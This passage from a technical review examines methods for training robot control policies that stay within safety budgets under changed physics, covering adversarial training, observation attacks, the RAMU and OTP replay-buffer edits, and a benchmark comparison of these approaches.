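Pinto and colleagues tried this on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. In the pole-balancing task, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep it from falling. Agents trained this way kept more of their reward when mass and friction changed. Even without any disturbance, the best two-legged walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 with ordinary training. The best one-legged hopper and the best swimmer gained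 nothing. These results all concern reward, and the experiments set no safety budget.

The adversary's strength needs a limit, because very large forces made learning unstable and a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible. The method also relies on simulation, where the adversary can have what Pinto and colleagues call "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction of the floor. In a real warehouse, applying even an ordinary push requires a machine.

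### Replaced actions

An adversary that acts through the robot's own motors needs no such machine. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), in which the adversary takes over at random moments. If π is the agent's policy and π̄ the adversary's, the robot follows the mixture

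$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

At each step, the robot executes the adversary's action with probability α and the agent's action otherwise. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the worst possible adversary policy, π̄.

A second version blends the two actions at every step, so the motors receive (1 − α)*a* + α*ā*. If the agent commands one metre per second forwards, the adversary commands the same speed backwards and α is 0.1, the robot receives a command of 0.8 metres per second forwards. Tessler and colleagues compare the first version to a sudden shove and the second to a constant drag, like that of a heavier load.

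The PR-MDP is a special case of the robust problem with an uncertainty set, and α sets the size of that set. The engineer doesn't have to describe possible environments, but the protection is limited because the adversary can only do what the robot's motors can do. If no motor command moves the robot sideways, the adversary cannot reproduce the effect of a patch of oil that makes it slide sideways.

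Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best policy for the PR-MDP in small problems that it can solve exactly. With neural networks, it is a heuristic. They tuned α on the simulated hopper, trying values from 0.01 to 0.2 with five training runs per setting. They tested each policy over 100 episodes on body masses not used in training. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for the PR-MDP, while the blended version showed no clear pattern. In most of the simulated domains, both versions beat ordinary training, even without disturbances. The PR-MDP did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for that task.

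### Corrupted observations

Another kind of adversary changes what the agent perceives rather than the robot's body or motors. When the robot is in state *s*, the agent receives a false state *s̃* within a distance ε of *s* and chooses an action suited to *s̃*. A five-centimetre error in the position reading may cause a collision at a tight corner, even though it is harmless in an open aisle.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a driving agent against such an adversary. The adversary first picks an unsafe action, then computes a change to the observation that pushes the driving policy towards that action. It plans over several steps because one altered observation is rarely enough to cause a crash.

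*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests observation attacks under a cost constraint in four simulated tasks where a ball or a car must move quickly without leaving a safe area. In one task, an ordinary constrained policy earned a reward of 808 at a cost of 8 without an attack. An attack designed to maximise cost raised its reward to 904 and its cost to 76. Results varied widely between runs, but average reward rose under this attack in all four tasks. The agent can earn more by breaking the safety constraint, so an adversary that minimises reward would tend to miss these attacks, and an operator who watched only the reward would see an improvement.

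They also trained policies against the cost-maximising attacker, then tested them against a different attacker whose false readings drift further from the truth over time.

| Task | Cost against the attacker used in training | Cost against the drifting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, circular track | 8.58 | 25.32 |
| Ball, straight run | 4.58 | 29.32 |
| Car, circular track | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Car, straight run | 0.44 | 0.36 |

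In the two ball tasks, much of the protection applied only to the attacker the agent had trained against. One remedy is to train against several adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) keeps a group of them and updates only the few that currently do the most damage. Updating the whole group worked badly, even against the worst adversary in that group.

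TCRL estimates the worst case directly. For each state, it works out the set Ω(*s*, π) of actions that false readings within the allowed distance could trick the policy into taking. The Bellman target for cost then assumes the worst of them:

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s',\pi)} Q_c(s',a').$$

This estimate does not need a trained attacker, but the agent still collects its training rollouts under attack. Costs against the drifting attacker fell to 3.84 and 1.56 in the two ball tasks. Against the cost-maximising attacker, TCRL did somewhat worse than the policies trained against that attacker.

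### An adversary that looks for harm

For safety, the adversary has to pursue cost. A reward-minimising adversary in the warehouse could do its job by parking the robot, which would teach the agent nothing about collisions. Queeney and Benosman turn the PR-MDP into a safety method by training the adversary to solve

$$\max_{\bar\pi}\; J_{p,c}(\pi_{\text{mix}}).$$

The agent must then meet its safety budget in rollouts that include the adversary's interference. α is set to 5%, and the adversary is updated once for every ten updates of the agent.

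Adversarial training can also aim at a stricter constraint than an average budget. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent that never enters a failure state, whatever the disturbance. Their method needs a safety margin *g*(*s*), such as the distance to the nearest shelf, which turns negative when the agent fails. One network, *Y*, estimates roughly the smallest margin that the current policy will leave under its adversary. A second network learns a value that combines reward with safety:

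$$Q(s,a,d) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\left\{r + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\min_{d'} Q(s',a',d')\right],\; Y(s,a,d)\right\}.$$

The last term limits how much future reward can contribute. If a disturbance could force a collision after some action, *Y* is negative for that action, and no amount of later reward can make it attractive.

Rao and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, with five training runs per task and 300 test rollouts per trained policy. An adversary also attacked during the tests. The method's highest average cost on any task was 0.03, on the hopper task. A safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions, had no violations on that task but earned a reward of 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the new method. On one walking task, a Lagrangian method earned more than the new method (3,963 against 2,870), but its average cost was 0.25. The proof of safety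 covers only small problems with exact estimates, so the guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that someone can define a smooth safety margin, which is difficult to do in a cluttered real environment.

### How many harmful actions?

Queeney and Benosman train for one million steps in runs of 1,000 steps. At α = 5%, the adversary chooses about 50,000 of the actions, or 50 in each run. At 10%, the value Tessler and colleagues settled on, it chooses about 100,000, or 100 in each run. Even at 5%, practically every run includes an intervention, since the probability of 1,000 steps without one is about 5 in 10²³. An adversary that applies forces, like the one Pinto and colleagues used, can do so at every step.

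For a robot that receives 20 commands per second, one million steps is about 14 hours of driving, and at a 5% intervention rate the adversary takes over once a second on average. Early in training, the adversary has learned little and its actions are only erratic, but they become more harmful as it improves. It cannot choose when to intervene, so most interventions come when the robot has room to recover, but some come when the robot is moving fast beside a shelf. The tasks in these experiments assign at most one unit of cost per step and allow 100 units per run. If every intervention at a 10% rate led to a single unit of cost, the interventions alone would use up that allowance.

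The adversary's interventions are harmless in a simulator, but Queeney and Benosman consider them "potentially dangerous" on a real system. Queeney and colleagues found that the interventions do add to the cost of training.

A policy that solves the PR-MDP version of the safety problem keeps its average cost within budget even while the adversary interferes, so the last training runs may be acceptably safe. Early runs may go over budget because the agent is still learning such a policy.

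The PR-MDP can run in a single environment and does not need adjustable physics, so in principle a team could use it on a real robot without a simulator. However, the team would have to allow harm while the robot learns.

Training against an adversary also requires keeping training separate from use, as Queeney and Benosman point out, because researchers typically test the finished policy with the adversary switched off. A delivery robot that keeps learning on the job has no such separation. Leaving the adversary on damages real deliveries, but with it off, the new data no longer contain the disturbances that taught the policy to be careful.

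The reverse problem arises when the interfering component helps the agent. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, most of them with a monitor that corrects unsafe actions, and found that agents risk becoming dependent on it. They tested their agents both with and without the monitor. Testing both ways also makes sense for a policy trained against an adversary, since the policy will operate without the adversary once deployed.

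### Can the adversary be made affordable?

The simplest way to reduce the damage is to intervene less often, but this also reduces the protection. At α = 1%, a million steps still contain about 10,000 interventions, or ten per run. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates the PR-MDP to uncertainty sets that limit how far the next-state probabilities can move. For example, the robot normally clips a shelf at 1% of tight corners, but at 3% on a polished floor. If each corner is one step and the adversary's action always hits the shelf, training at α = 5% raises the chance of a collision at each corner to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, which covers the polished floor. At α = 1%, the chance rises only to about 2%, so the polished floor falls outside the guarantee.

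Another approach limits how hard the adversary pushes. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, train it to maximise a ratio,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\right]},$$

where *w_k* is the disturbance at step *k* and *c* measures how badly the controller does its task. Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. In a simulated task with a double pendulum, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of all the methods compared at every force level, including one beyond the training range. On an easier pendulum the advantage was smaller. The main purpose is to keep training stable, and the method gives no formal guarantee of robustness. A real machine would still suffer the pushes that remain.

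A team can also train against the adversary in a simulator, which removes the physical danger but means the team again needs a simulator and faces the sim-to-real gap. The PR-MDP has simpler simulator requirements than domain randomization because the team doesn't have to vary the simulator's parameters. But the adversary learns to exploit the simulated robot's weaknesses, and the real robot may have different ones.

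Robots can safely train against an adversary on some real tasks. Pinto and colleagues mention a 2016 project in which two agents trained together, one as the other's adversary, and the robot became better at grasping. A failed grasp usually means a dropped object, which someone can pick up again. A warehouse robot carrying a heavy load past people could injure someone if it failed, so success at grasping is little evidence that training against an adversary would be safe there.

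The agent might also learn from an adversary that never controls the robot. Tessler and colleagues tested this by letting the agent alone choose actions during data collection and using the adversary only when the algorithm updated its estimates. The blended version kept most of its advantage over ordinary training. The PR-MDP, which later became a safety method, lost its advantage, so it needed the harmful actions to take place during the rollouts. Queeney and colleagues avoid these actions by using a different kind of adversary, which alters recorded transitions after the robot has finished driving.

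## Can a robustly safe policy be learned from one ordinary training environment?

A robot trained only on a dry warehouse floor gets no experience of slippery ones. But it collects thousands of records of what its actions do, and a program can edit those records afterwards. Two methods learn from edited records. Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), by Queeney and Benosman, edits each record at random in several ways and gives more weight to the versions that turn out worse. Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP), by Queeney and colleagues, trains a network to find the most harmful edit. Neither method needs an adjustable simulator or an adversary that interferes with the robot.

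The robot drives and fills its replay buffer as it would under any ordinary solver. A standard solver then uses the recorded next state *s′* to compute the Bellman target for cost. RAMU and OTP put an altered next state *s̃′* in its place:

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\, V_c(\tilde s').$$

The recorded cost of the step stays the same, and only the estimate of what follows changes. So an action looks dangerous if a slightly different result would have led to trouble, even when the recorded result was harmless.

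Adversarial training can make the same kind of change during a rollout. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) gives the example of an adversary that moves the vehicles around a self-driving car after the car has acted, so the car has to choose its next action in the altered traffic. By contrast, an edit to the replay buffer exists only within one calculation, and the next recorded step still starts from where the robot really was.

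### Random edits to a recorded step

RAMU stretches or shrinks the movement that the robot actually made:

$$\tilde s' = s + (s' - s)(1 + x).$$

Here *x* holds one random number for each coordinate of the state, drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, so the average size of a change is ε. Queeney and Benosman use ε = 0.10, so if the robot moved 50 millimetres forward, RAMU samples landing points between 40 and 60 millimetres. Because the changes are percentages, the same ε works for positions, angles and speeds.

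Each value of *x* represents an environment in which this action would have had a slightly stronger or weaker effect. The random draws therefore define a distribution μ over transition models, centred on the training environment. An engineer only has to choose ε to define this distribution, whereas domain randomization requires a list of physical parameters.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the training environment and store the transitions.
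2. Take a batch from the replay buffer, draw *n* values of *x* for each transition, and compute *n* altered next states.
3. Let the policy choose an action in each altered state, and compute a Bellman target from each.
4. Sort the *n* targets, combine them into one with more weight on the worse ones, and use the result to update the Q function. Do this separately for cost and for reward.
5. Update the policy with any ordinary CMDP solver.

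Queeney and Benosman use CRPO as the solver and set *n* to 5, because larger numbers brought no meaningful improvement.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Suppose the robot is driving towards a shelf, and the five altered steps give cost targets of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, with the longest step the most costly. The plain average is 6 and the worst case is 10. RAMU picks a value in between with a distortion risk measure, which starts from a function *g* that rises from *g*(0) = 0 to *g*(1) = 1. With the costs sorted from highest to lowest, the weight of the *i*-th is

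$$w_i = g\!\left(\frac{i}{n}\right) - g\!\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right).$$

If *g* is a straight line, all the weights are equal. If *g* rises steeply at first and then flattens, the highest costs get the largest weights.

Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing:

$$g(u) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and η sets the degree of caution. They choose η = 0.75. For the highest of five costs, *u* = 0.2 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84. Adding 0.75 gives −0.09, and Φ(−0.09) is 0.46, so the highest cost gets a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.20. The table compares this with other ways of combining the five targets.

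| Weight on a cost target of | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Combined target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 7.9 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

For reward, RAMU sorts the other way, so the lowest reward gets the largest weight. The same five numbers would then give about 4.1.

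Five draws understate the risk somewhat, because they rarely include the most harmful changes. If future cost rises in proportion to how far the robot travels, the Wang transform at η = 0.75 and ε = 0.10 would make each step count as about 8% longer than recorded, given unlimited draws. With five draws, the average is about 6%.

### What RAMU guarantees

When *g* is concave (it flattens as it rises), the risk measure is "coherent", which means it has four properties. If costs rise in every possible environment, the measured risk cannot fall. Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that amount. Doubling all costs doubles the risk. The risk of the average of two sets of costs is never higher than the average of their risks.

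Every coherent risk measure also has a second description, as the worst average over a set of probability distributions. Queeney and Benosman use this fact to prove that RAMU's problem is equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{\beta \in \mathcal{U}^+} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}\left[J_{p,r}(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\beta \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}\left[J_{p,c}(\pi)\right] \le B.$$

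Each β is a reweighted version of μ, and the sets 𝒰⁺ and 𝒰 contain the reweightings that the risk measure allows. The problem is distributionally robust because the opponent chooses a distribution over environments rather than a single environment.

In the example with five altered steps, the opponent starts from five equally likely models and may shift probability towards the bad ones. With η = 0.75, no single model may have more than 0.46 of the probability, and no two together more than 0.69. The most harmful choice within these limits gives the weights in the table. Sorting the targets therefore finds the worst distribution without training an opponent. Queeney and Benosman also prove that each exact update reduces the largest error in the Q function to at most γ times its previous size, so the usual learning procedure still converges.

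The guarantee covers the worst allowed average over environments, so RAMU's target of 7.9 would be too low if the real floor always produced the result with a cost of 10. The theorem also concerns the exact problem, which a neural network trained on a finite number of samples may not solve.

### Searching for the most harmful edit

OTP starts from an uncertainty set. To decide which transition models belong in it, Queeney and colleagues measure how much work it would take to turn the training environment's next states into another model's. One can picture the probability of each next state as a pile of sand. A transport plan ν specifies how much sand goes from each old next state to each new one, and *d*(*s′*, *s̃′*) is the price of moving one unit. The optimal transport cost is the price of the cheapest plan:

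$$\mathrm{OTC}(\hat p, q) = \inf_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s',\tilde s')\sim\nu}\left[d(s',\tilde s')\right],$$

where *p̂* is the training environment's distribution over next states and *q* is the alternative. The uncertainty set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) contains every *q* whose transport cost is at most κ. The Wasserstein distance in SPiDR is the special case in which the price is the distance moved.

Transport cost also works in deterministic environments, where some other measures fail. If an action always moves the robot exactly 50 millimetres in the training environment and 51 millimetres in another model, the transport cost between the two is tiny, but their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. A set based on that divergence could never include the second model.

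For a state with *m* coordinates, Queeney and colleagues base the price on percentage changes:

$$d(s',\tilde s') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\tilde s'_i - s_i}{s'_i - s_i} - 1\right)^2.$$

Searching through every distribution in this set would be impractical. Their main theorem replaces it with a search for a function *g* that moves next states:

$$\sup_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s'\sim q}\left[V_c(\tilde s')\right] = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\left[V_c(g(s'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\left[d(s',g(s'))\right]\le\kappa.$$

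The proof gives transport a price λ, much as a Lagrangian method prices cost. The worst case then equals

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\left[\sup_{\tilde s'}\; V_c(\tilde s') - \lambda\left(d(s',\tilde s') - \kappa\right)\right].$$

For a fixed penalty rate, the program can treat each recorded next state separately and look for the altered state that adds the most future cost after subtracting the penalty for reaching it. Queeney and colleagues show that searching over functions leads to the same penalized problem.

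In practice, a small neural network δ supplies the edits:

$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)\left(1+\delta(s,a,s')\right).$$

This formula is the same as RAMU's, except that the number is learned instead of random. One network learns to raise future cost and another to lower future reward, and both train alongside the policy on the same batches from the replay buffer. Queeney and colleagues limit the typical edit to 2%, measured as a root mean square over the batch, and each individual edit to 4%.

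Because the 2% limit applies to an average, the network can make its largest edits where they do the most harm. Suppose half the recorded steps are beside a shelf, where extra movement is three times as harmful as in an open aisle. With one coordinate, the most harmful edits are then about 2.7% beside the shelf and 0.9% in the aisle. The theorem sets a separate limit κ for each state and action, so the practical algorithm does not follow it exactly. Queeney and colleagues note that clipping the network's output could enforce the separate limits.

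The theorem also has a gap when the training environment is deterministic. Suppose a step always moves the robot exactly 50 millimetres, the limit is 2%, and the robot hits a shelf if it travels 51.25 millimetres. A function can send the recorded next state to only one place, at most 51 millimetres from the start, so it cannot produce a collision. But the uncertainty set also contains a model that moves the robot 50 millimetres on half of all attempts and 51.4 millimetres, into the shelf, on the other half, because the average squared relative change is below 0.02². The proof assumes that a single function can carry out the best transport plan, but here the best plan splits one outcome into two. The practical algorithm can partly make up for this because it may edit one step by up to 4% if it edits others less.

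### Why OTP's guarantee is stricter

OTP's constraint has to hold in every environment in the uncertainty set, while RAMU's has to hold only for the worst allowed mixture of them. If the five altered steps in the earlier example made up the whole uncertainty set, OTP's stricter approach would use a cost target of 10 where RAMU uses 7.9. A policy could then satisfy a limit of 8 under RAMU and still break it in one of the five environments. Queeney and colleagues describe RAMU's robustness as softer for this reason, and in their tests OTP's policies stayed within their cost budgets more often.

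A stricter guarantee does not always make the agent more cautious, because caution also depends on the size of the uncertainty set. When future cost rises in proportion to distance along a single coordinate, RAMU at its usual settings treats each step as 6% to 8% longer, while OTP's changes average only 2%. In a robot with dozens of joints, OTP can be the more cautious method because it can push every joint in the harmful direction at once. RAMU changes every joint at random, so harmful and harmless changes partly cancel out.

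### A separate worst case for every step

Both methods rely on rectangularity, so the opponent may choose a separate worst case for every state and action. For OTP, the full uncertainty set is the product of the sets for single steps:

$$\mathcal P = \bigotimes_{(s,a)} \mathcal P(s,a).$$

RAMU makes the same assumption about its distribution μ. This is why both methods can edit one recorded transition at a time.

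The assumption does not match most physical changes, since a heavy load stays heavy at every corner. RAMU draws a new *x* each time it uses a transition, as if the load changed at every step. Independent changes like these tend to cancel out. Suppose the robot takes 100 one-centimetre steps. If the floor makes every step 10% longer, the robot goes ten centimetres too far. If each step instead changes independently by an average of 10% in either direction, the total error is typically about one centimetre.

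Averaging over independent changes would therefore badly underestimate the effect of a lasting one. The Wang transform corrects for this by giving more weight to harmful changes at every step. With unlimited draws, it treats the 100 steps as about eight centimetres too long in total. OTP's adversary also shifts every step in the harmful direction.

But rectangularity also allows combinations that no real floor would produce. The opponent can make the robot surge forward as it nears a shelf and then respond weakly when it tries to turn away, even if no single load or friction level would cause both. An agent that prepares for such combinations may give up more reward than any real environment requires.

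### Changes outside the set

The guarantees hold only for environments that the edits can represent. Someone has to choose ε and the risk measure in RAMU, and the transport cost and the limit κ in OTP. The recorded data cannot determine these choices because they cover only the training environment. Queeney and Benosman tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.20 in two simulated running tasks. Larger values kept the safety cost within budget more reliably but reduced reward.

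It is also hard to tell whether a particular physical change lies inside the set. Both methods were tested on robots with longer poles, different torso lengths or denser bodies, but neither paper shows that these changes are small enough to fall inside it. The test results are evidence that the methods work on such changes, but those results do not follow from the theorems.

Some changes fall outside the set however large the engineer makes ε. If the robot drove straight ahead, neither method can turn that record into a sideways slide, because increasing zero sideways movement by any percentage still gives zero. OTP explicitly forbids any change to a coordinate that did not move. Even if the robot drifted one millimetre sideways, ε = 0.10 would increase that to at most 1.2 millimetres, whereas a patch of oil might move the robot 20 centimetres.

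Late commands cause a similar problem. If the brakes respond one step late, the robot does not slow down at all during the first step. That is a 100% reduction in the recorded change of speed, but RAMU accounts for reductions of at most 20%.

OTP's theorem allows other transport cost functions, including ones that permit sideways movement. To use one of those, an engineer has to decide how much sideways movement is plausible, which requires some of the knowledge about disturbances that the percentage-based edits were meant to make unnecessary.

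### Estimates where the robot has never been

An edit is useful only if the Q function gives a sensible value for the altered state. In ordinary training, the next state of one transition is usually the starting state of the following one, so the replay buffer also records what happened from there. The buffer has no record of what follows an altered state, so the network has to estimate that state's value from nearby states the robot visited.

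This may work well for small edits. A robot that has driven past a shelf at many distances can probably estimate the danger of being a few millimetres closer. The estimate is less reliable when separate changes to position, speed and joint angles produce a state that the robot has never been in, or that is physically impossible.

Dangers that never appear in the data are a more serious problem. Suppose the robot has always stopped 20 centimetres short of the edge of a loading dock, and an edit moves it five centimetres closer. Everything it has experienced nearby was harmless, so the network is likely to predict a low cost there too. The agent then gets no warning about the edge. OTP's adversary cannot find the danger either, since it searches for high values in the same Q function. It may also find places where the network overestimates cost, making the agent avoid them unnecessarily.

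One partial remedy is to train several Q functions and check where their estimates differ. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robust reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a method called RORL that uses ten of them. RORL lowers the estimated value of a nearby altered state when the ten estimates differ, which makes the agent more cautious about states that its data cover poorly. SPiDR similarly penalizes disagreement between simulators, but RORL's ten networks are trained on the same data, so they may all rate the edge of the dock as safe if that data includes no accident there. Theorists have also proved that, for some problems of this kind, no method is guaranteed to learn a robust policy efficiently from one environment.

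### The robot can still cause harm while it learns

RAMU and OTP can train for robustness on a real machine without a simulator. Queeney and Benosman give this as a main advantage, because good simulators do not exist for every system. But the agent still learns by trial and error, starting with an untrained policy. The edits can make that policy safer only after the Q function has learned which results are costly, and much of that learning comes from costs the robot has already incurred. Queeney and colleagues say they do not directly address safe exploration.

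The results suggest that OTP makes training slightly safer, at least in simulation. With CRPO as the solver, the policies were within budget for 98% of training with OTP and 97% without it. With a Lagrangian solver, they were within budget for 91% of training with OTP and 85% without it. One likely reason is that the agent becomes more cautious as it learns, and the same cautious policy collects the next batch of data.

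Even at 98%, training can do a lot of harm. About 20 of the 1,000 training runs used a policy that exceeded its budget. With a budget of 100 units per run, an agent that never exceeded it could still accumulate 100,000 units of cost. That may be tolerable if a unit of cost means a joint bending slightly too far in a simulator, but it would not be if each unit were a collision in a warehouse.

Queeney and colleagues suggest adding a mechanism that corrects unsafe actions during training. This could protect the robot, but it would also change the data the agent learns from. If the mechanism always stops the robot well short of the dock's edge, the replay buffer contains no falls, so the Q function has even less information about what happens at the edge. The agent would need to learn about the danger in another way, such as through a cost for each corrected action.

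### Later work on altered next states

Some later work gives the idea stronger mathematical support. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) studies learning from one continuous record of an agent's experience in problems with a finite number of states. Its uncertainty set lets an opponent move up to a fraction σ of the probability from any next states to any others. The most harmful change moves probability from the best next states to the worst state in the whole environment.

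Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst state anywhere is worth 0. The average value is 7.2. With σ = 0.1, the opponent moves 0.1 of probability from the best outcome to the worst state, which lowers the average to 6.2. Jiao and Li's algorithm achieves this by replacing the recorded next state with the worst one in a fifth of the cases where the robot reached the best outcome. It estimates from the data how often to do this, and does not need a model of the environment or a simulator.

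They prove that the algorithm closely approximates the best robust Q function, and they bound how much data it needs. The bound is inversely proportional to how often the agent encounters the rarest combination of state and action. The agent must therefore keep trying every action in every state, including driving at full speed towards a shelf. Their problem has a reward but no safety budget, so the proof does not show how to collect the data safely.

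Other methods change the source of the alternative outcomes or the kinds of uncertainty they represent. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) adds an adversarial model to a learned model of the environment, so the adversary doesn't need access to a simulator during training. The adversarial model could represent changes that are not simple percentages, although it would depend on how well the learned model fits. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) argues that an agent should guard against chance as well as model uncertainty. RAMU guards only against uncertainty about which environment the agent will face, and gives no extra weight to unlucky runs within one environment.

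*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and the rectified method by Ma and colleagues belong to a separate line of research that improves solvers for robust CMDPs. Better solvers would help methods such as OTP use their altered transitions well, but they would not add hazards missing from the training data, such as the edge of the dock.

For robots that already have a good simulator, As and colleagues returned to training in many simulated environments with SPiDR. They also trained a policy with RAMU in a single simulated environment, using the default settings, and ran it on a real Go1 robot. The robot followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. They suspect that one training environment was not enough for the move to hardware. They note that RAMU could be combined with domain randomization, since it can alter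 recorded transitions from many simulators as easily as from one, but they did not test the combination.

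## How do the methods compare when tested on the same tasks?

RAMU did well in simulation, though its policies later fell over on the Go1 robot. Queeney and Benosman compared it with domain randomization and adversarial training on five simulated tasks, and Queeney and colleagues later added OTP and a more aggressive adversary to the comparison. Every method used the same solver and amount of training, so differences in their results should come mainly from how they prepare for altered environments.

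### The shared experiment

The five tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite, which adds safety constraints and adjustable physics to a standard set of simulated control problems. In one, a cart swings up a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves part of its track. In two, a two-legged walker walks or runs and incurs a cost when a joint moves too fast. In the other two, a four-legged robot walks or runs and incurs a cost when a joint bends too far. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, with at most one unit of reward and one unit of cost per step. The safety budget is 100 units of cost per run, so a policy can break its constraint in a tenth of its steps and still count as safe.

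The experimenters trained every method for one million steps with CRPO as the solver, from five random starting points (seeds) per task, which gave 25 policies per method. They then changed one physical property at a time and ran each policy ten times at each setting. They varied the length of the pole by up to 25% either way, the walker's torso from a third of its normal length to five thirds, and the density of the quadruped's torso by up to 50%.

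Domain randomization trained on the middle half of each of these ranges. Another version varied the wrong parameter in training, either the mass of the pole instead of its length or the friction of the ground instead of the robot's torso.

| Method | Safe outcomes | Reward | Cost | Needed during rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing extra |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | Nothing extra |
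| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | Nothing extra |
| Adversarial, 10% interventions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary |
| Adversarial, 5% interventions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Adjustable simulator |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Adjustable simulator |

An outcome counts as safe if one policy stayed within its budget in one test environment. Reward and cost are averages relative to standard safe training. The tests ran with the adversary switched off.

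### Which policies stayed safe

Standard training met the budget in only about half of the test cases. OTP and the 10% adversary met it most often, and the one-percentage-point gap between them is not statistically significant, but OTP earned significantly more reward. The 10% adversary was the only robust method that earned less reward than standard training. Halving its interventions raised its reward to OTP's level but reduced the share of safe outcomes to 82%.

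OTP was also safe more often than RAMU, as expected from its stricter guarantee. RAMU's slightly higher reward could be chance. Queeney and Benosman tested another version of RAMU that weights all the altered outcomes equally instead of giving the bad ones more weight, and it was safe in 74% of cases. So most of RAMU's improvement over standard training came from editing the records, and the extra weight on bad outcomes added six percentage points.

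Domain randomization earned the most reward by a clear margin, but was safe less often than OTP, RAMU or either adversarial method. In the two running tasks, it often exceeded the safety budget in environments outside its training range. When training varied the wrong parameter, it was barely safer than standard training, and on the pole task it broke the constraint in more test environments than standard training did. Building an adjustable simulator may therefore add almost no safety if the engineer guesses wrong about what will change.

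The overall figures don't show how much results vary between tasks. Adversarial training brought the quadruped's cost close to zero, while OTP met the budget more often on the pole and walker tasks. The overall ranking may therefore not hold for a particular robot.

### The cost of training

Queeney and colleagues also measured each method's cost in the training environment during the final stage of training, including the effect of the adversary's interventions. On the quadruped tasks, adversarial training had the highest cost, although the same policies incurred almost none with the adversary turned off. OTP had the lowest training cost overall. These figures leave out the harm done in early rollouts.

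The choice of solver also affected when the harm occurred. Queeney and colleagues reran the experiment for standard training and OTP with a Lagrangian solver instead of CRPO.

| Method and solver | Within budget during training | Safe outcomes in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, CRPO | 97% | 51% |
| Standard training, Lagrangian | 85% | 62% |
| OTP, CRPO | 98% | 87% |
| OTP, Lagrangian | 91% | 92% |

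The Lagrangian solver produced safer policies but exceeded the safety budget for more of training. Queeney and colleagues suggest that the extra unsafe exploration may have made the final policies safer. If so, that tradeoff is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real warehouse floor it would cause collisions. The result also shows that OTP's advantage doesn't depend on CRPO.

### Reasons for caution about the ranking

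Queeney led both experiments and helped design both RAMU and OTP. Researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own methods, but the adversary started from default settings that Tessler and colleagues had chosen for tasks without a safety budget.

Domain randomization had an advantage over the other methods because it had already trained on part of the test range. But the experimenters chose how wide its training range was. An engineer who expected a torso 50% denser than normal would probably have included that density in training, and might have got safer policies. The 76% therefore depends on the chosen training range and is not the technique's limit.

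The constraints also required agents to give up little reward. For each task, Queeney and Benosman tried four levels of strictness and kept the strictest one at which CRPO could still earn as much reward as an agent with no constraint. No level achieved this in the two running tasks, so they kept the one that came closest. In a warehouse where every safe route is slow, the more cautious methods might look much worse.

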